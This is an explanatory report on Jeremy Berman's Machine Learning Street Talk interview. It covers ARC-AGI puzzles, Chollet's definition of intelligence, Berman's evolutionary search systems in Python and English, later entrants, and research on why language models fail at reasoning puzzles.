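# Jeremy Berman on Machine Learning Street Talk: ARC, search and reasoning

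## The interview, the ARC puzzles and Chollet's definition of intelligence

On 27 September 2025 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) published *New top score on ARC-AGI-2-pub (29.4%)*, a 68-minute interview with the AI researcher Jeremy Berman. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that François Chollet began in 2019 to test whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule. Berman had just set the top score on the public leaderboard for the second version. He and the host, Tim Scarfe, discuss the program behind that score and its 2024 predecessor, but they spend most of the interview on wider questions: whether neural networks can reason or only match patterns, how a model could keep learning without losing earlier knowledge, how understanding differs from a store of facts, and where new ideas come from.

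Berman came to AI research from startups. When his first ARC entry topped the leaderboard in December 2024, he was co-founder and co-CEO of Params, where programmers could book calls with engineers about particular projects, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He has called that entry his first AI research project. By the time of the interview, he was a research scientist at Reflection AI, where he trained large language models. He later joined the founding team of humans&, which aims to build AI that can understand and assist a person over the long term, as he told the newsletter Roko's Basilisk in *Why ARC Is Still One Of The Hardest Tests for AI*.

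### What an ARC puzzle looks like

An ARC task opens with a few solved cases, usually two to five. Each pairs an input grid with the output grid that some unstated rule produces from it. This report calls them training examples; they have nothing to do with the data from which a language model learned. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input, the test. Grids run up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten colours, which a computer handles as the digits 0 to 9. Here is a small invented puzzle, in which 0 stands for an empty cell:

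```
Training example 1
input        output
0 3 0        0 0 0
0 0 0        0 0 0
0 0 0        0 3 0

Training example 2
input        output
2 0 0        0 0 0
0 0 4        0 0 0
0 0 0        2 0 4

Test
input        output
0 5 0        ?
6 0 0
0 1 0
```

The rule in English: every coloured cell falls straight down its column until it reaches the bottom edge or lands on another coloured cell. The answer to the test is therefore:

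```
0 0 0
0 5 0
6 1 0
```

Neither training example shows one cell landing on another. A simpler rule, "copy each coloured cell to the bottom row", reproduces both examples but fails on the test, where it would put the 5 and the 1 in the same place. Most people would solve the test without noticing this problem, because they see the cells as solid objects.

Chollet meant ARC to draw on this sort of knowledge. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, borrows from developmental psychology a list of assumptions that people seem to be born with. Objects hold together and do not pass through each other, and some are agents with goals. People can count and compare small numbers, and they have a basic sense of distance, direction, inside and outside. A puzzle may rely on any of this, but not on things people learn later, such as words, arrows or the rules of chess.

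Many version 1 puzzles are about this hard. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, puts most of them at one or two reasoning steps, which left them open to brute force. Entrants in the first competition, in 2020, mostly had a computer try enormous numbers of candidate programs until one fitted. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that the best entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks and all the entries combined solved 49%.

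Version 2, which appeared in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. A version 2 variant of the falling puzzle might have a grey bar along one edge to show which way the cells fall, and a small key in the corner to show which colour each cell takes when it lands. The solver would have to work out both rules, including what the bar and the key mean, and the key's meaning would be specific to that puzzle. Chollet and colleagues also included puzzles in which the position of each piece depends on where the previous piece ended up, so the solver has to work through the steps in sequence to find the result.

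People need longer for version 2 tasks than for version 1 tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on a third version made of interactive games, gives solving times of about 30 seconds for version 1 and 300 seconds for version 2. Chollet and colleagues had earlier measured an average of 2.7 minutes for version 2, so the 300-second figure is rough.

### The leaderboard and the human scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs two separate contests. One is a prize competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, where programs run on limited hardware without internet access. This rules out the leading commercial models, which run on their owners' servers. The other is a public leaderboard with no prize money. ARC Prize opened it in 2024 because many people wanted to know how those models would do, according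 to *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. Entrants may call any commercially available model, provided that their code is open source, finishes within 12 hours and costs no more than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize does not limit spending on training the model beforehand.

The puzzles that decide a score are hidden, despite the leaderboard's name. ARC Prize runs each version 2 entry on 120 unpublished tasks. It calls these tasks semi-private because entries send them over the internet to the companies whose models they use, so some could leak. A separate set of 120 private tasks decides the prize competition. Because some puzzles are ambiguous, a program may submit two answers for each test grid. On the falling puzzle, it could submit both the stacked answer above and one in which the 5 vanishes. To check for overfitting, ARC Prize also compares an entry's score on the hidden tasks with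 its score on published ones. Under its current policy, it accepts a version 2 result only if the two scores are within three percentage points of each other.

Berman set his records on this leaderboard. Roko's Basilisk introduces him as the winner of the ARC challenge in 2024 and 2025, which confuses the leaderboard with the prize competition. A team called NVARC won the 2025 prize competition, under its tighter rules, with a score of 24.03%.

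Human performance is harder to state. When it launched version 2, ARC Prize (2025) published two sets of human figures. A "human panel" scored 98% on version 1 and 100% on version 2, while the average person scored 64.2% and 60%. The 100% means that each task was solved by at least two people within two attempts, not that any one person solved them all. The 98% appears to be one person's score, since two people took the original hidden tasks of version 1 and got 97% and 98%. Because the two panel figures measure different things, they don't show that version 2 is as easy for people as version 1.

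For the version 2 figures, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in live sessions and paid them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each task solved. On the tasks that made it into the benchmark, 66% of attempts at a test grid succeeded. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background made no clear difference. The semi-private tasks, which are used for the leaderboard, may be harder than that average suggests. According to *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a chart in the paper shows that about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task out of the nine or ten who tried it, or at most 53%. The post's author adds that the payment scheme rewarded people for skipping hard puzzles, so someone with time and patience might do better.

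In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, his account of the record, Berman writes that smart humans can get 100% on a batch of 100 version 2 challenges. ARC Prize's published figures don't show anyone doing so. They support the weaker claim that people with no special training can solve each puzzle, usually in a few minutes, but any given person will probably miss a third or more.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

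Chollet's reason for testing machines on unfamiliar puzzles is that he separates skill from intelligence. If developers know the task in advance, they can buy almost any level of skill at it, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enough practice. *On the Measure of Intelligence* therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The full formula also averages over the different courses that training might take, and weights each task by its value. Without those parts it comes to this:

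$$\text{intelligence} \;\approx\; \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Skill is how well the learner ends up doing on new cases of the task. Chollet defines the other three quantities using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task well enough. In the falling puzzle, S is "fall and stack".

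- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of S that someone would still have to write if they already had the untrained system and the shortest program that fits the training examples. In the falling puzzle that shortest program is something like "copy to the bottom row", and the stacking is what remains to be written. If the simplest fit also works on new cases, the difficulty is zero.
- Priors are the fraction of S that the system already contains before training starts. Knowledge that has no bearing on the task hardly counts.
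- Experience is the relevant new information about S that the learner receives in training, added up step by step and divided by the length of S. Repeating what a learner has already absorbed adds nothing, but a slow learner who still needs the repetition accumulates more experience on the way to the same skill.

There is no general method for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate this score exactly for a real system. It instead serves as a guide to what a good test should control for.

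Two imaginary learners with made-up numbers show how the formula works. Asha and Ben both end up solving nine out of ten new falling puzzles, so each has a skill of 0.9. Both start with priors of 0.1. Asha learns from three examples, which contain little information (experience 0.2) and leave her to work out most of the rule herself (difficulty 0.7). Ben needs thousands of examples that cover nearly every arrangement, including stacks (experience 0.8, difficulty 0.2). Asha's score is 0.9 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.1. Ben's is 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.2. They would do equally well on an exam, but Asha's score under the formula is about ten times higher. A program whose author had typed in the falling rule would score close to zero, because it would have almost nothing left to learn.

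Chollet presents this as a useful definition, not the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to it.

Testing language models raises a more practical problem. Chollet wrote in his 2019 paper that nobody should use a test of this kind on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes, and language models have read a vast amount of human writing. ARC Prize has noted that many of them trained on data from the code-sharing site GitHub, which contains solutions to the published version 1 puzzles. The hidden tasks guard against plain memorisation, but they don't show how much a model knew beforehand or how much practice it had. A leaderboard score therefore gives the skill in Chollet's formula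 but not the denominator. Since 2025 ARC Prize has reported the cost per task next to each score, as a measure of efficiency. But the price of an answer doesn't measure the information that went into learning, and Chollet's formula leaves out computing costs.

### Berman's practical test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the goal of building a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Berman agrees with Chollet and describes AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. In practice, he writes, AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize had proposed nearly the same test six months earlier.

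The practical test differs from the definition because it doesn't measure efficiency. A machine that learned everything in Ben's way would pass, as long as its practice had covered every task people thought to set. The test is demanding because the people who set the tasks can study a finished system and look for its gaps, which is how ARC Prize designed many of the version 2 puzzles. It is less clear how anyone would know that there were no gaps left to find. The test also needs a cut-off for "easy for people", since the average tester missed about 40% of version 2.

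### Chain of thought, reinforcement learning and thinking models

The language models Berman relied on changed a good deal between his two entries. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. When Berman wrote *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* in 2024, he still had to ask in his prompts for chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer.

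In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the variety that matters most here, the reward depends on a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. The researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists it among the three main methods of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into something useful.

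Thinking models are language models trained with reinforcement learning on their chains of thought. They write long reasoning before they answer, without being asked to. OpenAI's o1, an early example, was still in preview when Berman made his first entry. His second entry used a later thinking model, xAI's Grok-4.

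## Evolutionary search with programs in Python and in English

When a language model answers an ARC puzzle with a grid, nothing in the grid shows whether it is right. If the model writes a program that turns inputs into outputs, anyone can run it on the training examples, where the puzzle supplies the answers, and discard it if it fails. Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, applied this idea on a large scale by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each version 1 puzzle. He picked the 12 most promising, showed the model what each one produced, and sampled about 3,000 attempted repairs. A majority vote among the programs that fitted every training example decided the answer.

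On 100 public puzzles, the repairs raised Greenblatt's score from 37% to 50%. He estimated that reaching 50% without them would have required about 100,000 programs per puzzle, because each doubling added only about three percentage points. His method scored 43% on the hidden tasks, the record when Berman began.

### The 2024 system

Berman kept the Python programs but relied much more on revision. He called his method evolutionary test-time compute: candidates evolve while the system works on a puzzle, and the model's weights stay as they are. He used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, which scored 14% on the hidden version 1 tasks by itself, according to ARC Prize. For each puzzle, the system goes through these steps:

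1. Sonnet writes 50 Python functions, enough to solve many easy puzzles outright, and then 200 more if the puzzle needs them.
2. The system runs every function on the training examples. It ranks them by the number of whole grids they get right, and then by the number of correct cells in the remaining grids. If any function gets every grid right, the search stops.
3. On a single-parent track, Sonnet revises the ten best functions one at a time, writing ten new versions of each. Two smaller generations follow, each with five parents and five new versions per parent.
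4. On a pooled track, which runs alongside, Sonnet sees several functions in one prompt and writes five new ones that combine them. This happens over two generations.
5. The system takes the two best functions from any generation that give different answers to the test, and submits both answers.

A hard puzzle can use up to 500 functions from 31 prompts.

The pooled track is meant to get the search out of local maxima, which are candidates that beat everything similar to them but still don't solve the puzzle. Berman describes a puzzle with three training examples. Thirty functions solve the first two, one function solves only the third, and none solves all three. Ranking by whole grids fills all ten parent places from the thirty, so the search loses whatever the other function got right. For the pooled prompt, the system instead picks the three best functions for each training example, which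 includes the one that solves the third. But pooled prompts are longer and cost more, and models attend less closely to long prompts. Berman reasoned that if pooling doubled the price and improved accuracy by only 30%, running the cheaper prompt twice might be better. He therefore used both tracks.

The system scored 53.6%, nearly four times what Sonnet scored on its own. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a total cost of $2,900 for this run and $40,000 for Greenblatt's, although the larger figure seems inconsistent with the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit.

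Berman also compared two ways of using 200 calls to Sonnet on 60 training puzzles: a single generation of 200 functions, or four generations of 50. The single generation solved 42 puzzles and the four generations solved 45. He took this as confirmation that extra generations help, but a gap of three puzzles is very weak evidence. Even if the four generations solved every puzzle the single generation did, plus three more, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. If each approach solved some puzzles that the other missed, the evidence is weaker still.

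Berman adds that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, which leaves 26 from the first 50 functions. If the shallow search also solved about 26 puzzles with its first 50 functions, its other 150 solved about 16 more without any revision. Greenblatt's jump from 37% to 50% is better evidence that revision helps, at least for a model that doesn't already check its own work at length.

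### The 2025 system

Two weeks after Berman set his first record, a preview of OpenAI's thinking model o3 beat it with 75.7%, at $200 a task. When Berman returned to the leaderboard in September 2025, he also used a thinking model, Grok-4. He kept the cycle of scoring and revision but evolved instructions in plain English instead of Python functions.

Grok-4 first writes 30 instructions. Sub-agents, which are further calls to Grok-4, then apply each instruction to the training inputs, treating each input as if it were the test. The system gives each instruction a fitness score by comparing the resulting grids with the correct outputs. If no instruction gets every grid right, Grok-4 revises the top five separately. Each revision prompt includes the grids that the instruction produced, the correct grids, and a text diagram of the cells that differ. If that fails too, Grok-4 writes five new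 instructions from one prompt containing the five best. The process therefore produces at most 40 instructions, from 36 prompts.

This system scored 79.6% on version 1, at $8.42 a task, and 29.4% on version 2. ARC Prize lists the total cost of the version 2 run as $3,648, or $30.40 for each of the 120 hidden tasks.

The falling puzzle from the previous section shows how a round works. Suppose that these three instructions are among the first 30:

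| Instruction | Training example 1 | Training example 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move every coloured cell down two rows | Correct | 8 of 9 cells correct | Wrong: the 6 and the 1 leave the grid |
| Copy every coloured cell to the bottom row of its column | Correct | Correct | Wrong: the 5 and the 1 need the same place |
| Let every coloured cell fall until it reaches the bottom edge or another coloured cell | Correct | Correct | Correct |

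Writing the 30 instructions takes 30 calls to Grok-4. Applying each instruction to two training examples takes another 60, assuming one call per grid, so the first round uses 90 calls. The search then stops because two instructions have perfect scores. Two more calls produce two answers to the test, for a total of 92. The copying rule and the stacking rule have the same fitness score, but the system can still solve the puzzle by submitting one answer from each.

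If every instruction had been as flawed as the one about moving down two rows, the search would have gone on. Because the 4 had disappeared from the second example, Grok-4 might change "down two rows" to "down to the bottom" in the individual revision. A full search on this puzzle takes 122 calls: 40 to write instructions, 80 to apply them and two to answer the test. With four training examples, it would take 202.

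### Breadth and depth

Revision could supply up to half of the candidates in 2024, over as many as three later generations, but at most a quarter in 2025, over no more than two rounds. According to a machine-written summary of the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Berman found that version 2 called for more breadth than depth, partly because thinking models already revise their ideas internally before they answer. That leaves less for an outer loop to correct. Thirty separate attempts still give thirty chances to start from a different guess about the rule, whereas revision tends to stay close to the original guess. Berman had warned in 2024 that a search with many generations and few attempts in each can overfit to its parents and get stuck.

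Pooling had also become harder. Thinking models write so much that, on many puzzles, a prompt with more than two instructions went over the token limit and stalled the response. Even when the prompt fitted, the extra material sometimes made Grok-4's reasoning worse. Berman's final design still pools five instructions, but only as a last resort. He says he arrived at this design after extensive experimentation, though he gives no figures for Grok-4 like those from his 2024 depth test. The case for breadth therefore rests on a plausible explanation and his experience.

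### English against code

Berman gave up Python because he found many version 2 rules too complex to express in it without unwieldy, brittle code. Even the simple falling rule, which takes one sentence in English, needs a function like this in Python:

```python
def transform(grid):
    rows, cols = len(grid), len(grid[0])
    out = [[0] * cols for _ in range(rows)]
    for c in range(cols):
        free = rows - 1
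        for r in range(rows - 1, -1, -1):
            if grid[r][c] != 0:
                out[free][c] = grid[r][c]
                free -= 1
    return out
```

The version 2 variant, with its grey bar and colour key, needs only one or two more sentences in English. In Python, the function must also locate the bar, work out which edge it lies along, separate the key from the falling cells and read the key. A mistake in any of these steps makes the output wrong. According to notes on the interview on the site VoiceRank, the difference is five bullet points of English against dozens of lines of Python.

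The idea of treating English instructions as programs for ARC goes back at least to 2022. That year, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues suggested in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* that people may find ARC so much easier than computers do partly because people readily write and follow instructions in a general language, while computers had to work in restricted ones. By 2025, models could follow such instructions well enough for a search to use them. Berman told Roko's Basilisk that models had become strong enough to reason about the instructions and verify them. Trelis claims in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the approach was impossible with models weaker than Grok-4.

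The drawback of English is that a model has to interpret each instruction and may get it wrong. A Python function gives the same output every time and takes almost no compute to run. If Grok-4 misapplies a correct English rule, the rule gets a low fitness score and may drop out of the search. A vague instruction, such as "let the cells fall naturally", might get a high score because Grok-4 fills in the missing details. That is less of a problem than it sounds, because Grok-4 also applies the instruction to the test and may fill in the same details again.

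In his 2024 post, Berman argued that searching through a model's guesses works on ARC because the training examples show which guesses are good. Open-ended problems, such as judging whether an argument is sound, have no such examples. He warned that a model trained to judge the argument would have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote it, so a verifier for AGI might itself need to be AGI.

The 2025 system has only part of this problem. Grok-4 carries out the instructions, but ordinary software checks the results by comparing each grid with the known answer. Without known answers, the system would have no fitness score, whether its programs were in English or Python.

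### How much English contributed

We can't tell from Berman's two records how much the switch to English helped, because he changed the model and the balance of the search at the same time. A better comparison is a Python system that Eric Pang entered in the same month. Pang built on Berman's 2024 method and added a library of programs, so that when the system finds a useful program for one puzzle, it can reuse the ideas on later ones. Kellogg reports in *the top 2 ARC entries are by individuals* that Pang tried several models and chose Grok-4 because it worked best. Kellogg later added that Berman had combined models from five companies, but Berman's own post describes a system that runs on Grok-4.

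| System | Language of programs | Version 1 score | Version 1 cost per task | Version 2 score | Version 2 cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 alone | None | 66.7% | $1.01 | 16.0% | $2.17 |
| Pang | Python | 77.1% | $2.56 | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| Berman | English | 79.6% | $8.42 | 29.4% | $30.40 |

On version 2, Berman's system scored 13.4 points more than Grok-4 alone, and Pang's scored 10 points more while still using Python. Berman's lead over Pang is about four tasks out of 120. With so few tasks, luck could easily account for it, because the standard error of the difference is nearly six points. Berman also spent almost eight times as much per task. Some of the extra cost comes from using English, since applying every instruction requires paid use of Grok-4, while Pang could run his programs almost for free.

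This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using English instead of Python, because Pang's library may have made up for weaknesses in Python and Berman's larger budget may explain his small lead. A controlled test would give both languages the same search, model and budget. It would also include Grok-4 making independent attempts on the same budget, to show how much the evolution adds. The existing results do count against Berman's claim that evolving Python functions "hits a wall" on version 2, since a system that used Python achieved most of the gain over Grok-4.

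### Refinement loops and the return to code

In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) called refinement loops the central theme of progress. In a refinement loop, a system repeatedly transforms a program, using feedback to move it closer to a goal. The review's first two examples are Berman's and Pang's systems, which both generate candidates, check them and repeat. ARC Prize also applies the idea to a thinking model's chain of thought, which it treats as a program in natural language. On one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while the more intensive Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

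This definition is so broad that it covers almost any process of trial and correction. ARC Prize says more specifically that for current reasoning systems to be reliable, the underlying model must know enough about the subject and the task must provide feedback that a machine can verify. Berman had described the same limit, the need for feedback, in 2024.

Outer loops were still useful with stronger thinking models, even though these models already revise their work internally. The company Poetiq built an outer loop around Gemini 3 Pro and raised the model's ARC version 2 score from 31% to 54%, but the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a task.

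In 2026 several leading systems went back to code. Imbue (2026) used a model to evolve Python programs, much as Berman had in 2024, and scored 95% on the public version 2 evaluation tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model explains the rule in English before it writes the code, so the system gets both a short description and a program it can run exactly. The system also raised the score of a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, to 2.8 times its original level.

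Symbolica (2026) tested more directly what running code adds. On the same public tasks, it compared models reasoning in text alone with the same models working as agents that could run code and delegate work to other agents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.03% in text and 85.28% as an agent, and GPT-5.2 scored 59.81% and 70.27%. Running code may not explain the whole difference, because the agents could also delegate.

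English instructions remained competitive too. ARC Prize's community leaderboard includes a system from Noemon that writes, validates and refines a set of instructions. It scored 92.5% on public version 2 tasks, also with Gemini 3.1 Pro. By then, the model's strength probably mattered more than whether the programs were in Python or English.

Code is also used in ARC-AGI-3, where the player must discover the rules of a game by playing it. Sergey Rodionov's entry on the community leaderboard uses a coding agent that writes a Python model of the game, checks it and plans moves by running it. It scored 99.0% on the public games for $400. Ryan Brown's Retrodict, which scored 99.9%, requires each proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history of the game before the agent makes more moves. The recorded moves are used to check rules, as training examples are in the grid puzzles, and each new move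 adds another check.

Schema, another system for these games, is a harness, which is software that feeds a model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. It reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its developers' announcement, which the Hacker News user westurner quotes. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a rival harness that keeps the game's history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. Its developers cite research in which this method used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and a similar harness, at about the same scores. Their agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

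Systems also made progress on the games in ways other than writing code. ARC Prize notes that only one of the winners of its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize used an agent that writes code. It also reports, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that GPT-6 Astra developed its own symbolic shorthand.

All these systems depend on a trained neural network to suggest good candidates. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) tests how far evolutionary search can get without one. Their system, AlexNot, uses hand-built pattern-matchers for the basic knowledge that ARC assumes, and it favours programs that are accurate and short. Berman's fitness scores don't reward brevity, so a Python function that just stored the answer to each training example would get a perfect score in his 2024 system, even though it contained no general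 rule.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public version 2 evaluation tasks, at $0.000035 a task. Grok-4 alone had scored 16% on the hidden tasks at about 60,000 times the price. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 prize competition with 24.03%. Together the two programs scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which suggests that AlexNot can solve some puzzles that NVARC misses.

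## Why language models fail at puzzles that people find easy

Even Berman's record-setting 2025 system failed about 85 of the 120 hidden version 2 puzzles. He has given two explanations of why language models fail at such puzzles, one with each of his records, and in the second he partly retracts the first.

### Berman's two diagnoses

In 2024 Berman thought that language models couldn't reason deductively. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are. For example, if all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal. Induction generalises from past cases and can always turn out wrong. In his view, language models can only do induction because they learn by predicting the next word, so they only imitate deduction. The imitation often works because sentences that sound correct tend to be correct. He compared a model to a parrot, which will repeat more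 true statements if it lives in a courthouse than in a madhouse. His evidence was Sonnet 3.5's output on ARC, most of which contained claims that didn't follow from the model's own assumptions.

Berman accepted that a large enough model might imitate deduction so well that nobody could tell the difference. He would call a model AGI if it could discover special relativity from data that predates 1905. But he suspected that AGI would need a new architecture, and he sketched one based on Yann LeCun's JEPA, which hides part of its input and predicts the features of the missing part instead of its exact pixels. A language version would hide a stretch of text that expresses a concept and train the model to predict a representation of that concept, so two phrasings of the same idea could count as nearly the same answer.

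By September 2025 Berman had spent months training large models with reinforcement learning, and he no longer asked for a new architecture. Next-word prediction teaches a model which words sound right, and reinforcement learning on chains of thought teaches it which ones lead to right answers. He described this reinforcement learning as forcing the weights to be logically consistent, but he thought the process was incomplete and left "dead reasoning zones", areas of a model's weights where logic doesn't work.

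Berman says he has more than 100,000 traces in which thinking models wrote obviously false instructions. A model would think for 20 minutes and then confidently describe an object as symmetrical when it plainly wasn't. Even when corrected, it failed to identify the error. He argues that people have gaps in their knowledge but not in their logic, so a logical economist who learns to code becomes a logical programmer.

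Readers can't calculate an error rate from the number of traces because Berman gives no total. His system also keeps trying on puzzles it can't solve and stops early on those it can, so failures are overrepresented in the collection.

The claim about people is also too strong, because human logic depends on subject matter too. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing, say, A, K, 4 and 7, and have to choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The correct choice is the A and the 7, but most people get it wrong. When Griggs and Cox (1982) gave people a problem with the same logical form about the legal age for drinking beer, nearly three quarters solved it, while almost nobody solved the abstract version. However, people don't usually keep insisting that a lopsided shape is symmetrical.

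### Fused circuits and transfer between subjects

Berman thinks the dead zones arise because models learn reasoning tied to particular subjects. Training on mathematics produces mathematical reasoning and training on code produces coding reasoning, with only partial transfer between them. He suggests that people use one compact core of logic for everything. A model has only fragments of that core, scattered among its subjects, and may have none that applies to an unfamiliar puzzle.

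If he is right, training on one subject should help much less with others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning-tuned models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and ordinary instruction-following. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to the other subjects. The team then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The versions that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost general abilities, while those trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects.

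That second result suggests that poor transfer comes partly from the training method. It supports Berman's optimism about reinforcement learning more than his claim that reasoning stays tied to its subject.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, reports more mixed results. The researchers assembled about 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six areas and compared training on one area with training on several. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from other areas. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained in the same area. This seems to be because pretraining, the initial stage of predicting text, includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Reinforcement learning on almost anything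 may then bring out skills that a model already has, but it can't do the same for skills the model barely has. ARC puzzles probably require skills of the second kind.

These experiments measure scores, but the claim about fused circuits concerns what happens inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that a component for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active both in plain sums and when the model worked out the year of a journal volume from its number, so at least some of the machinery is shared between subjects. When they asked the model how it had added two numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which didn't match what they had observed. This is a reason for caution about Berman's traces, since a model's written account of its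 reasoning can differ from the computation that produces the answer.

The interview also cites a broader hypothesis about how training can go wrong. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw nearly the same picture of a skull. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred the first over many generations by choosing images they liked. The researchers trained the second to copy the finished picture using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. When they varied single weights in the bred network, one weight might open and close the mouth while the rest of the skull stayed intact. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways unrelated to the skull's parts.

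They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as the skull's symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because ideas that should be independent affect each other. Fused circuits would be the same fault on a larger scale. But the experiment used tiny networks that each draw a single image, and extending its findings to large language models is still a conjecture. The experiment is most useful here for showing that two networks can give the same output with very different internal organisation.

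### Errors in seeing the grid

The model in Berman's example, which calls a lopsided object symmetrical, may instead have reasoned well enough about a grid it misread. People take in an ARC grid at a glance and see whether it is symmetrical without effort, but a language model usually receives it as a sequence of digits, row after row. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are 30 places apart in the sequence. Checking a 30-by-30 grid for left-right symmetry takes 450 comparisons, 15 in each row.

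In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023), Xu, Li and colleagues tested how much the format of the puzzles matters. GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 easy version 1 tasks when it read the grids as text. It solved nearly twice as many when a separate program first picked out the objects and gave it a description of them. On a set of simpler, one-row puzzles, GPT-4 got a nearly perfect score with these object descriptions.

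Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two steps more strictly in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, using models that can process images. A model first described each image without seeing the others, so it couldn't work out the rule at that stage. A model then had to find and apply the rule using only the descriptions. Across three sets of ARC-like puzzles, they concluded that perception accounted for most of the gap between models and people, and traced about 80% of the failures they inspected to errors in perception. However, their puzzles were simpler than those of version 2, and describing an image already takes some judgement about what matters.

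*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of failure. Models had to give the rule as well as the answer for puzzles built around simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". With text grids, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people's did. With images, accuracy fell sharply, though models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone would therefore overstate the models' understanding of the text puzzles and understate their understanding of the image puzzles.

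Misperception doesn't explain every failure in the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 either. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded attempts by two models that scored below 1%. In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but never built a correct theory of the game. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen that one action turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never connected the two. GPT-5.5 tended to have the right idea and then abandon it. For example, it noticed that one game involved mirrored movement but kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

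### Neural networks and symbols

If models see the pieces and can't combine them, the fault may lie in neural networks themselves. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic case for this in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by saying that thoughts, like sentences, are built from reusable parts, and that the mind operates on their structure. A neural network might learn either thought without the other, so its design doesn't guarantee both abilities. They argued that a network built to guarantee both would merely implement a symbolic system.

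Chollet proposes combining neural networks with program search. He considers neural networks good at perception and intuition, where small changes in the input should make small changes in the output. For exact rules, where one wrong symbol can ruin a program, he favours searching through programs. But the number of possible programs multiplies with each step. With 100 building blocks, there are 100¹⁰ programs of ten steps, a 1 followed by 20 zeros. If a network can narrow the choice to three plausible blocks at each step, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, remain.

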